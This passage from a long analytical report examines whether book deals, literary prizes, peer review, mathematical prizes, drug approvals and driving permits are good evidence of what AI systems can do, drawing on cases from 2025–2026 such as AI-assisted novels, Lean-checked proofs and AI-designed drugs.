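The same uncertainty about origin led publishing companies to abandon books that they or others had already judged to be good. Falade, a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University in Texas, had sold a novel for a reported $2.4 million after a fourteen-way auction. An editor then accused him of using AI to write parts of it. Although the accusation does not establish that he did, he lost the deal, as KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reported in August.

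Thelyson Orélien's debut novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*, had won many literary awards and was due to appear in several languages when, in September 2026, a little-known account on X alleged that AI had written almost all of it. Orélien denied using AI, though he acknowledged past plagiarism. His publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, believed him at first. In October, after an outside analysis found traces of AI in the metadata of certain documents, it ended its relationship with him and said it would not reprint the novel. Boréal considers his denial disproved, but according to Reuters' *Canadian publisher says Thelyson Orelien used AI to write award-winning book* (2026), it conceded that "we still cannot know in what capacity AI was used". Metadata might show that someone opened a document in an AI tool, but not whether the tool drafted a chapter or corrected the spelling.

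Kathryn O'Connor Mertens also denies that AI wrote her novel, *Wild Horse Country*, which reportedly lost its agent after the allegation. She says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove that she wrote it herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

The text of these books stayed the same between the favourable decision and the unfavourable one. Bidders had thought Falade's novel worth a great deal of money, and prize juries had thought Orélien's worth an award. The later decisions responded to doubts about who, or what, had written the books. Peters and Ceci got similar rejections by changing authors' affiliations, but here the new information may bear on the author's honesty as well as on status.

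If the allegations were true and AI wrote much of the text, the favourable decisions would be strong evidence about AI. Editors with millions at stake, or juries comparing a book with the best of the year, would have preferred machine prose without knowing what it was. If the allegations are false, the decisions show only what three people can write. A useful test of AI fiction needs both a judgement of quality and a known origin, and the disputed books have been judged but their origin is not known.

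Publishers' new vigilance also gives writers who succeed with AI a strong reason to hide it. The known cases will therefore leave out the best-concealed successes, and they may include authors wrongly accused of using it. Counting them is a poor way to estimate how many good books AI has helped to write.

### Readers who do not know the source

Researchers can compare human and machine writing directly by producing the machine text themselves and hiding its origin from the judges. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They had writers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. In the version posted in October 2025, 159 readers, some of them experts, compared the passages in pairs.

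When the models worked from prompts alone, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the human writers. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on each author's complete works. The experts now preferred the AI writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. Lay readers, whose verdicts on the prompted passages had been mixed, also shifted towards the AI writing.

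A publisher who had seen only the prompted passages would have concluded that AI could not write literary prose. Fine-tuning a model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author. Fine-tuning also removed most of the clichés and other habits that software uses to recognise machine writing. The best detectors flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Publishers who rely on detectors will tend to catch only the weaker machine writing.

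The main limit of this experiment is that the passages were short. The longest was 450 words, and a 90,000-word novel is 200 times that length. Readers can't tell from 450 words whether a novel's plot collapses or all its characters talk the same way. The human writers were also imitating somebody else, which most of them would not choose as a way to show their talent. The $81 excludes the human labour of turning raw output into a coherent book.

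An earlier study, *Art or Artifice?* (2024), found a large human advantage in complete short stories. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues had ten creative-writing experts apply 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to 48 stories, 12 from the *New Yorker* and 36 by AI models. The AI stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professionals' stories. Those models date from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to what systems can do in December 2026. It still suggests that judges should read a whole work before anyone generalises from a good page.

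Poems avoid the problem because a reader can read a whole one. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery gave each of 1,634 people a mix of poems by one of ten well-known English-language poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed. In a second experiment, with 696 people, readers who were told nothing about authorship rated the imitations higher than the originals on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Most participants did not read poetry regularly, and Porter and Machery think they favoured the imitations partly because these were easier to understand. Readers who know the poets well might rate the originals higher.

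A 2025 survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos attracted attention for finding that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries couldn't tell AI songs from human ones. Participants classified three tracks. If a pass required all three answers to be right, someone guessing by coin toss would fail 87.5% of the time, so the figure is less dramatic than it looks. Failing to identify a song's origin also isn't the same as liking it, since a listener may find two songs indistinguishable because both are dull.

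### The same work under two labels

Other experiments keep the work constant and change what people believe about it. The largest body of evidence on writing comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, for which Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Telling readers that AI had produced a piece of creative writing lowered their evaluations by an average of 6.2%. The penalty largely persisted when the researchers tried various ways of softening it, such as presenting the AI as a collaborator.

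Haverals and Martin (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*. They used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial anecdote in 99 ways, and versions written by GPT-4. Some of their 556 participants saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw them swapped. The bias towards passages labelled as human was 13.7 percentage points among participants and 34.3 points among 13 AI models, so replacing human judges with AI ones would not remove the problem.

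In music, the penalty depends on the genre. In *AI composer bias*, Shank, Stefanik and colleagues (2023) told listeners that either a person or an AI had composed the same excerpts. The label made no difference to how much people liked electronic music, but they liked classical music less when they believed a machine had composed it. This fits the Australian case, where a dance record stayed on the radio after its producer disclosed its AI-generated vocals. However, a hit that listeners already know is hardly equivalent to an excerpt in an experiment.

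These effects are real but modest, and they make the survey phrase "good enough" less ambiguous. A work well above the required standard should still meet it after losing 6% of its rating, but one near the standard could fall below it. In a winner-take-all market, a small early loss of appeal might also become a large one. None of these participants had to buy a novel, spend ten hours reading it and recommend it to a friend, and the label could matter more, or less, to people who do.

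A 6% drop in readers' enjoyment cannot by itself explain why a publisher would abandon a book worth $2 million, so the companies were responding to something else.

### What charts and prizes are for

The gatekeepers reply that they set out to recognize human artistry, not to measure machines. Victoria Oakley, the chief executive of IFPI, says that official charts "celebrate human artistry and endeavour" as well as track sales. In its answers to common questions, ARIA said it had no interest in promoting AI music without human artistry, and distinguished "a human using tools" from "a performance without a human". The Grammy Awards have admitted only human creators since 2023.

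This is a reasonable purpose. A marathon excludes cyclists, but its results aren't evidence that bicycles are slow. A literary prize may likewise reward a person's imagination and labour. If so, the discovery that a machine wrote the winner is relevant to the jury's decision, even though the writing is as good as before. A publisher also relies on an author's word about the work it is buying, and Boréal's complaint was as much about Orélien's assurances as about his prose. On this view, observers are mistaken to treat an award for human achievement as a test of AI.

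The record companies also have commercial motives. Annabelle Herd, ARIA's chief executive, objects on grounds of consent and payment rather than musical quality. She argues that a chart rewarding "unlicensed AI output" would undercut the basis of the industry ARIA represents, because some music generators were trained on artists' recordings without permission.

The defence is weaker for charts than for prizes, because charts are also meant to measure what people listen to. Herd promises that the ARIA charts will remain "a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes", yet the new rules remove a song that Australians were consuming in large quantities. Billboard plans to identify AI songs and leave them in the rankings, which would preserve the count and show the public which successful songs are by people. If the labels are accurate, this would also be far more informative for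 observers of AI, because a song's absence would again be evidence about demand.

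## Does acceptance by journals and prize committees measure research ability?

A correct result is as useful from a machine as from a person, so scientific reviewers have less reason than chart compilers to care who produced it. In 2025 the company Sakana AI and its academic partners submitted three papers by an AI system for peer review at a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to the ICLR conference. The system, The AI Scientist-v2, proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, analyses the results and writes the paper. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* explains that the researchers picked this workshop because it invited work on a broad range of practical limitations of deep learning.

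The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports that the reviewers knew some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. This made the comparison close to blind, because any general suspicion of AI papers would have affected the human papers too, unless the AI papers were easy to recognise.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. That put it above the acceptance threshold and ahead of 55% of the papers by people, according to Sakana AI. The other two fell below the threshold. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw any accepted paper before publication, and did so. A count of published papers would therefore include none of the three, even though one was reviewed favourably.

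Three attempts give a mediocre system a good chance of at least one acceptance. If each paper has a 30% chance, the probability is

$$1-(1-0.3)^3 \approx 0.66.$$

This workshop was probably easier to get into than that. The paper scored higher than only 55% of the human submissions and still passed on its scores, so roughly 45% of submissions or more must have met the threshold. Three papers with a 45% chance each would produce at least one acceptance 83% of the time, and three with a 20% chance each would do so about half the time. One acceptance in three tries is compatible with any long-run acceptance rate between about 1% and 91%. The result shows that the system could write a paper of workshop standard, but it provides hardly any evidence of how often the system could do so.

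A system can also produce many more drafts than are submitted. If one draft in twenty is good enough, a batch of thirty will contain at least one good draft 79% of the time. A person who can spot and submit that draft makes the system look much more reliable than it is. Judging its reliability therefore requires the number of drafts that people read and discarded as well as the number of papers submitted.

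The Vector Institute concludes that the system could not consistently reach workshop quality and that none of the three papers came near the standard of the main conference. The system's developers concede in *The AI Scientist-v2* that it had trouble generating novel, high-impact hypotheses. These findings concern a system from early 2025. *Nature* has since published a paper on the project, but the journal assessed the developers' research on automated science, so its acceptance adds little to what the workshop reviews showed about the system's own papers.

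### Limits, suspensions and bylines

Since the workshop experiment, the places where scientists publish have changed their rules because of AI. Under arXiv's rules, each submitter can post only two new papers a month, so a researcher whose system writes fifty sound papers a month can post no more than a colleague whose system writes two. Ten co-authors who take turns submitting could post twenty. Once a system writes more papers than the limit allows, the number posted depends on how many people are willing to submit them rather than on what the system can write.

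The limit can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a system writes twenty papers a month and two are sound. Before October, its owner might have posted all twenty, and 10% of the posted papers would have been sound. An owner who can post only two will try to choose the sound ones. If the owner chooses correctly, 100% of the posted papers will be sound, even though the system hasn't changed.

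Under a second arXiv rule, authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as a reference to a paper that does not exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Good AI-written papers contain no such traces, so the papers that are caught will be a poor sample of what AI can write. Even careless papers may often go undetected. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes a critic who doubts that arXiv's staff can enforce the rule for so many papers.

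arXiv exists to share papers quickly, so a posting there was never a judgment of quality. According to The Decoder, however, arXiv now relies on journals and conferences to filter review articles and position papers in computer science. For those two kinds of paper, acceptance by a journal and a posting on arXiv are no longer separate pieces of evidence. The change does not apply to ordinary research papers.

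Authorship rules also affect the record because they put a human name on a paper whether an AI corrected the grammar or did the research. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote in May 2026 that authors are responsible for any errors, plagiarism or misleading content that AI tools put into their papers. Holding people responsible is sensible, since a suspension deters a person but not a program.

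Mathematicians have tried to agree on how to credit AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* was published in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, a Quanta Magazine article from November 2026, reports that the declaration reserves credit for humans. Among AI companies, OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. By November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution. Counting papers with an AI in the byline would miss nearly all of these, and counting disclosures would mix proofs that an AI found with proofs that it only helped to write up.

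### What a proof checker verifies

In mathematics, a result can be checked without a committee. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its unreleased systems about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* shows that smooth motion in three dimensions can break down in a finite time, which settles a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI published the proof both as an ordinary write-up and as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

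Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The author's reputation and prose style do not affect the result.

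This makes a checked proof much stronger evidence than an accepted paper. A weak system that submits hundreds of papers will eventually get a generous reviewer, but resubmitting a wrong proof doesn't make it correct. OpenAI tried its system on all six Millennium problems that were then open, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The five failures don't weaken the one success as evidence that the system can solve a problem of this difficulty, but they are relevant to how reliably it can do so. The scale of the effort is relevant too, since it involved up to 10,000 AI agents at once and about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model produces).

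People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. Take the twin prime conjecture, which concerns pairs of primes that differ by two and holds that such pairs never run out:

$$\text{for every } N \text{ there is a } p > N \text{ such that } p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are both prime.}$$

If whoever writes the code forgets the condition $p > N$, the numbers 3 and 5 satisfy the statement for every $N$, and Lean will accept a valid one-line proof of something trivial. An author can also tell Lean to assume a result without proof, so a careful reader has Lean list the assumptions behind a theorem. These checks take far less work than reading the whole proof, but for a theorem about fluids they still require someone who knows how to define a smooth flow with finite energy.

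The Navier–Stokes problem shows how much can depend on wording. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution and poses the problem in four versions. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI's system proved the two in which smooth motion can fail. Its fluid starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force. This answers the official question, which allows such a force. But someone who hears that "fluids can blow up" may well imagine a fluid that does so with nothing pushing it, which is a different theorem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of that theorem on 20 November, with heavy use of AI, as Terence Tao described that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

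On 26 October OpenAI released its other result of the autumn, a computer-checked AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, which in its quantum form describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof correctly establishes that the pure theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of the Millennium problem. The other half is to prove a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. That half was still open in late November, so headlines that credit AI with "solving Yang–Mills" are wrong.

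Five outside experts examined the Yang–Mills proof and accepted it in November. They were needed even with computer checking, because a theorem that a theory is well defined depends on a definition of such a theory, and physicists have to decide whether that definition captures what they mean. The experts also assessed attribution, which no proof checker can do, and found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

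### Who deserves the credit for Navier–Stokes?

Credit matters when measuring ability, because a system that finishes someone else's argument has done less than one that starts from nothing. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes both sides. OpenAI says it launched its own effort because it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster says OpenAI began after information about the pair's work had reached the company.

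Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, but got no answer about training. He says he is not accusing anyone. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the work before its public release. According to The Pioneer, the company accepts that its models may have benefited from records of how the pair used its products, with identifying details removed.

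The dispute affects what the proof shows about the system's ability, but not whether the proof is correct. Even a rumour helps a mathematician, since it suggests that a solution is within reach and that the effort is worth the money. If the drafts also influenced the model, the proof is weaker evidence that the system could have found the main idea unaided. Lean can't determine whether the drafts had an influence, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where its ideas came from.

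### Years between a proof and a prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and its rules put a long interval between a solution and an award. The current text, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), dates from September 2018 and sets these conditions:

- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute has published the solution. The Institute can relax this condition if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct.
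- At least two years have passed since that publication.
- The solution has achieved general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide, which the Institute may judge from articles, conferences and awards.
- The solution answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

If the Institute then thinks the case merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. After the committee reports, the Institute decides whether to award anything.

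So far the Institute has awarded one prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman put his proof online in 2002, and the Institute awarded the prize more than seven years later, in 2010 (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). AI has since produced the Navier–Stokes proof and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on 20 November 2026. The earliest possible dates below assume, very generously, that a qualifying journal published each proof on the day it was announced.

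| Problem | Proof made public | Earliest date for the Institute to consider a prize | Prize awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | 2002 | (before the current rules) | 2010 |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 September 2026 | September 2028 | not yet |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | November 2028 | not yet |

OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. If refereeing takes a year and the prize committee takes another, the prize could not come before September 2030. "AI solves a Millennium problem" has already happened, while "AI work wins a Millennium Prize" is at least two years away, though the two sound like the same event.

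Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, acknowledges that formal verification was far less developed when the Institute drew up its prize rules. The Institute still keeps them because they concern "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" as well as correctness. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) had already called the process "deliberately unhurried".

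Even a refusal in 2030 would reveal little about AI. Under its rules, the Institute must pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier insights, and may include the earlier author in the award. It may also withhold the prize when it cannot decide who deserves the credit, and the Navier–Stokes dispute makes that a real possibility. The Institute gives no explanation to the people whose work it evaluates and normally keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years, so outsiders would have to guess whether it refused because of a fault in the proof, a problem with the credit or an objection to the machine.

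Under the rules, a prize can go to "one person" or to several solvers "or their heirs", wording that fits people much better than programs. The rules don't mention AI, and only the Institute can interpret them, so it could presumably award the prize to the people behind a system or to nobody.

OpenAI has said that it will not seek the million-dollar prize. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) cites an estimate of at least $10 million for the computing and electricity. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* does not allow direct submissions, but OpenAI could still prevent an award by never sending the proof to a journal. A winner can also decline the prize, as Perelman did, partly because the Institute had not included Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. Whether an AI developer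 will "receive" a Millennium Prize therefore depends partly on whether the developer wants it.

### The Nobel Prize as a target

Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese systems biologist, proposed an even more demanding goal in *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021). He wants researchers to build, by 2050, a highly autonomous AI system that does science as well as the best human scientists and may make some discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system could make discoveries "worthy of" the prize without winning it, just as a song could be "good enough to reach the US Top 40", as the survey of AI researchers put it, without charting. But someone would still have to judge the discoveries by the Nobel committees' standard.

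The science prizes reward discoveries in physics, chemistry and medicine, which are harder to judge than results in mathematics. A program cannot confirm a claim about a disease by checking the logic. Other laboratories have to repeat the experiments, and the importance of a discovery may take decades to become clear.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the nearest case so far. Its developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in October 2024. The system had demonstrated its ability four years earlier in a contest that directly measured how accurately it predicted protein structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. The prize is not a partial success in the challenge, because it recognised the people who built AlphaFold 2, and the system did not choose its own research questions, which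 Kitano's system would have to do.

### Is solving a problem the same as doing mathematics?

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to using famous problems as a benchmark for AI. One of them, Tao (2026), posted their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures a week later.

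The medallists accept at the start of their declaration that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. But they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because whoever did it had almost certainly found new ideas on the way. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists object that AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work, and leave that work to others. They fear that a faster and faster supply of true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

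This view of mathematics predates current AI systems. Collas (2026) quotes the Fields medallist William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, made the same case for the Leiden Declaration in June, before any of the Millennium results, and complained that industry publicity distorts the public's idea of what mathematics is for.

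Not every mathematician agrees. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, published *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. In a reply printed in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Nguyen points to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took decades, runs to thousands of pages and cannot be fully absorbed by any one mathematician. Groups of mathematicians may have to interpret AI proofs in the same way. Nguyen's employer has a stake in the argument, but the example is strong because mathematicians accepted the theorem long before any machine could check it.

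The two sides disagree about what will happen after a proof, which people can observe. If mathematicians extract new methods from the Navier–Stokes proof and use them elsewhere, the proof will have done what the medallists want from a solution, whoever or whatever found it. If they confirm the theorem but learn nothing from the proof, the proxy will have failed in the way the declaration describes. Three months is too short to tell which will happen.

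The declaration exposes a gap in the evidence about research ability. Research includes choosing questions, explaining results and giving credit, as well as proving theorems. People had chosen the Millennium questions by 2000, and OpenAI's staff gave them to the system. The AI Scientist-v2 covered more of the process, from hypothesis to manuscript, but only at the level of a workshop. The best evidence for AI research ability at the highest standard is therefore about proving theorems, and the evidence for the whole research cycle comes from a much weaker system.

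On the medallists' view, a Millennium Prize would measure how far people have come to understand a proof. To judge general acceptance, the Clay Mathematics Institute counts the articles, conferences and awards through which that understanding develops. These take human time, and their number depends on how many specialists there are and what else they have to read. A correct proof that nobody studied would pass Lean's check but never qualify for the prize.

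## What do drug approvals, driving permits and patents show about AI?

Nobody can tell from a molecule's structure alone whether it will help patients, so drug regulators ask for evidence from people who have taken it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a drug's benefits against its harms, regardless of how the molecule was discovered. Approval "is not a prize for ingenuity", as Epstein and Niazi write in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026). States that license driverless cars also ask who will pay after a crash, and patent offices require an inventor who fits the legal definition. An AI system's ability affects some of these decisions a great deal and others not at all.

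### Eighteen months of design, nine years of testing

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein for the drug to block and to design a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes both uses.

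The program PandaOmics ranked possible drug targets using data from patients' tissue, networks of interacting genes, and scientific papers. The researchers restricted the search to kinases, a family of signalling proteins, and asked for novel targets that a small molecule could block. TNIK ranked first. To check the ranking method, they trained models on data from before a cut-off date and tested whether the models picked the targets that drug companies later took up. This test measured the AI's ability directly, without involving patients or a regulator.

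A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket on TNIK that the researchers had chosen. Chemists made and tested the promising ones. Some early molecules bound tightly to TNIK but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down quickly. Further work produced rentosertib. It took roughly 18 months to get from discovering the target to a candidate ready for preclinical development.

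The drug then entered the usual three phases of human trials, which test safety in a few people, look for signs of benefit, and measure the benefit in a larger group. The Phase IIa dates below come from *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug*. The future dates are the company's plan, which Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

| Stage | Dates | Participants |
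|---|---|---|
| Design | about 18 months from the end of 2019 | none |
| Phase I | results published March 2024 | 78 healthy people |
| Phase IIa | April 2023 to August 2024 | 71 patients, treated for 12 weeks |
| Phase III | September 2026 to December 2029 (planned) | 320 patients, treated for 52 weeks |
| Approval | September 2030 (hoped for) | |

On this schedule, design takes a year and a half out of nearly eleven years. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time for early discovery at two and a half to four years, so AI saved between one and two and a half years. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Epstein and Niazi discuss Anthropic's promise of tools that could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. If rentosertib had been designed ten times faster, Insilico would have saved another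 16 months and could hope for approval in May 2029.

Some of the remaining time is easier to shorten than the rest. Two years passed between the last patient visit in Phase IIa and the first dose in Phase III, which Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September. Recruiting 320 patients will take about two more years, though better software might speed that up. But according to Respiratory Therapy, the trial's main measure is the annual rate of decline in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. So each patient has to take the pill or a placebo for a year, no matter how capable the system that designed the drug is.

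In the Phase IIa trial, patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 mL of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL. These results were encouraging, but the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and it divided 71 people among three dosing schedules and a placebo, or about 18 per group. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026) lists rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

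If Phase III fails, it will be hard to tell what the result shows about AI. PandaOmics might have chosen a protein that matters little in the disease, even though Chemistry42 designed an excellent molecule to block it. Success would be more informative, because it would require both programs to have worked well enough.

### Which approval would be the first?

In late 2026, the AI-linked drug closest to American approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In a trial reported by Campbell (2026) in *EADV 2026*, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for deucravacitinib, an approved rival. The FDA has given zasocitinib priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). On 18 November, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline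 tracker* (2026) still listed no AI-discovered drug with FDA approval.

Whether zasocitinib would count is disputed. Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020. It assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining machine learning with simulations of how molecules bind to proteins. IntuitionLabs, which advises drug companies on AI, traces the work to about 2016 and notes that researchers had already validated the drug's target. AIAIAI.FYI quotes Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, as rejecting the label "first AI-approved drug".

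China may already have approved its first AI-assisted drug. *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* ("China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for sale"; Liu, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the country's regulator had conditionally approved a COVID-19 pill from Westlake University. The researchers screened a library of 49 billion compounds and found more than 100 promising ones. An AI model picked nine of these for them to make, and six strongly blocked the target viral enzyme. Over the next two years, the researchers improved the best molecule, retraining the model on the results of each round of experiments.

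| What counts as an "AI drug" | Drug | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI assisted the discovery | Westlake's COVID-19 pill | conditional approval in China |
| Physics simulations and machine learning helped find the molecule | zasocitinib | FDA decision due March 2027 |
| AI chose the target and generated the molecule | rentosertib | approval hoped for in September 2030 |

The choice of definition changes the milestone's date by four years. Human Progress' *How AI uncovers new ways to tackle difficult diseases* quotes a Professor Deane, who says that no definition of an "AI discovered" drug exists yet and that people were heavily involved in every example so far. The disease also affects the date. Westlake's project took three and a half years from discovery to the end of its trials, no doubt partly because mild COVID-19 lasts days while lung scarring develops over years. If Insilico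 had used the same software to find a drug for an infection, it might have had an approved drug by now.

A first approval would also say little about whether AI improves a drug's chances. AIAIAI.FYI gives the FDA's usual rates of progress as about 70% in Phase I, 33% in Phase II and 25–30% in Phase III, so roughly 6% of drugs that enter human trials pass all three. Insilico has permission to begin human trials for 13 of its candidates. Even if each had only the ordinary 6% chance, and the chances were independent, at least one would get through with probability

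$$1-(1-0.06)^{13} \approx 0.55.$$

The success rate over many drugs is a better measure. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) reports that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate. About 40% had succeeded in Phase II, close to the usual rate, though only about ten molecules had got that far. A plausible explanation is that AI helps chemists avoid toxic or badly absorbed molecules, which tend to fail early, but helps less with predicting whether blocking a particular protein will treat a disease.

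### A second pair of eyes in Sweden

Radiologists already use AI to read mammograms, and researchers in Sweden have tested it in a randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

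Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did. Interim results had already shown that using AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

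The saving depends on the local rule that each mammogram is read twice. A 44% cut from two readings per woman leaves about 1.1. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a clinic that copied the Swedish method might find more cancers but would have slightly more work for its radiologists. A company selling the software could therefore use reduced staffing needs as a strong argument in Sweden, but not in the United States.

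A radiologist read every image in the trial and people decided which women to recall, so the trial did not test AI working alone. American law also requires a qualified doctor to interpret mammograms, and that doctor can be sued for a missed cancer. These rules keep a responsible person in the process, but they also mean ordinary practice produces no record of how well the software would do without one. If no American hospital screens women by AI alone, the reason could be the software's accuracy, the law or the fear of lawsuits, and the absence of such screening would not show which.

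### The same car in San Francisco and New York

Driverless cars allow a cleaner comparison, because one company runs much the same system under different rules. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver and had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. For the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) estimated an 85% reduction in these crashes in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare even among human drivers. For injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections, the reduction was 96%.

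When Waymo made its February announcement, its cars were carrying passengers without a driver in six metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. In New York City, Waymo had been testing since August 2025 under a permit that required a trained specialist at the wheel, because state law does not allow an empty driver's seat. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to let driverless taxis operate elsewhere in the state. She withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature, though the cars had not become less capable.

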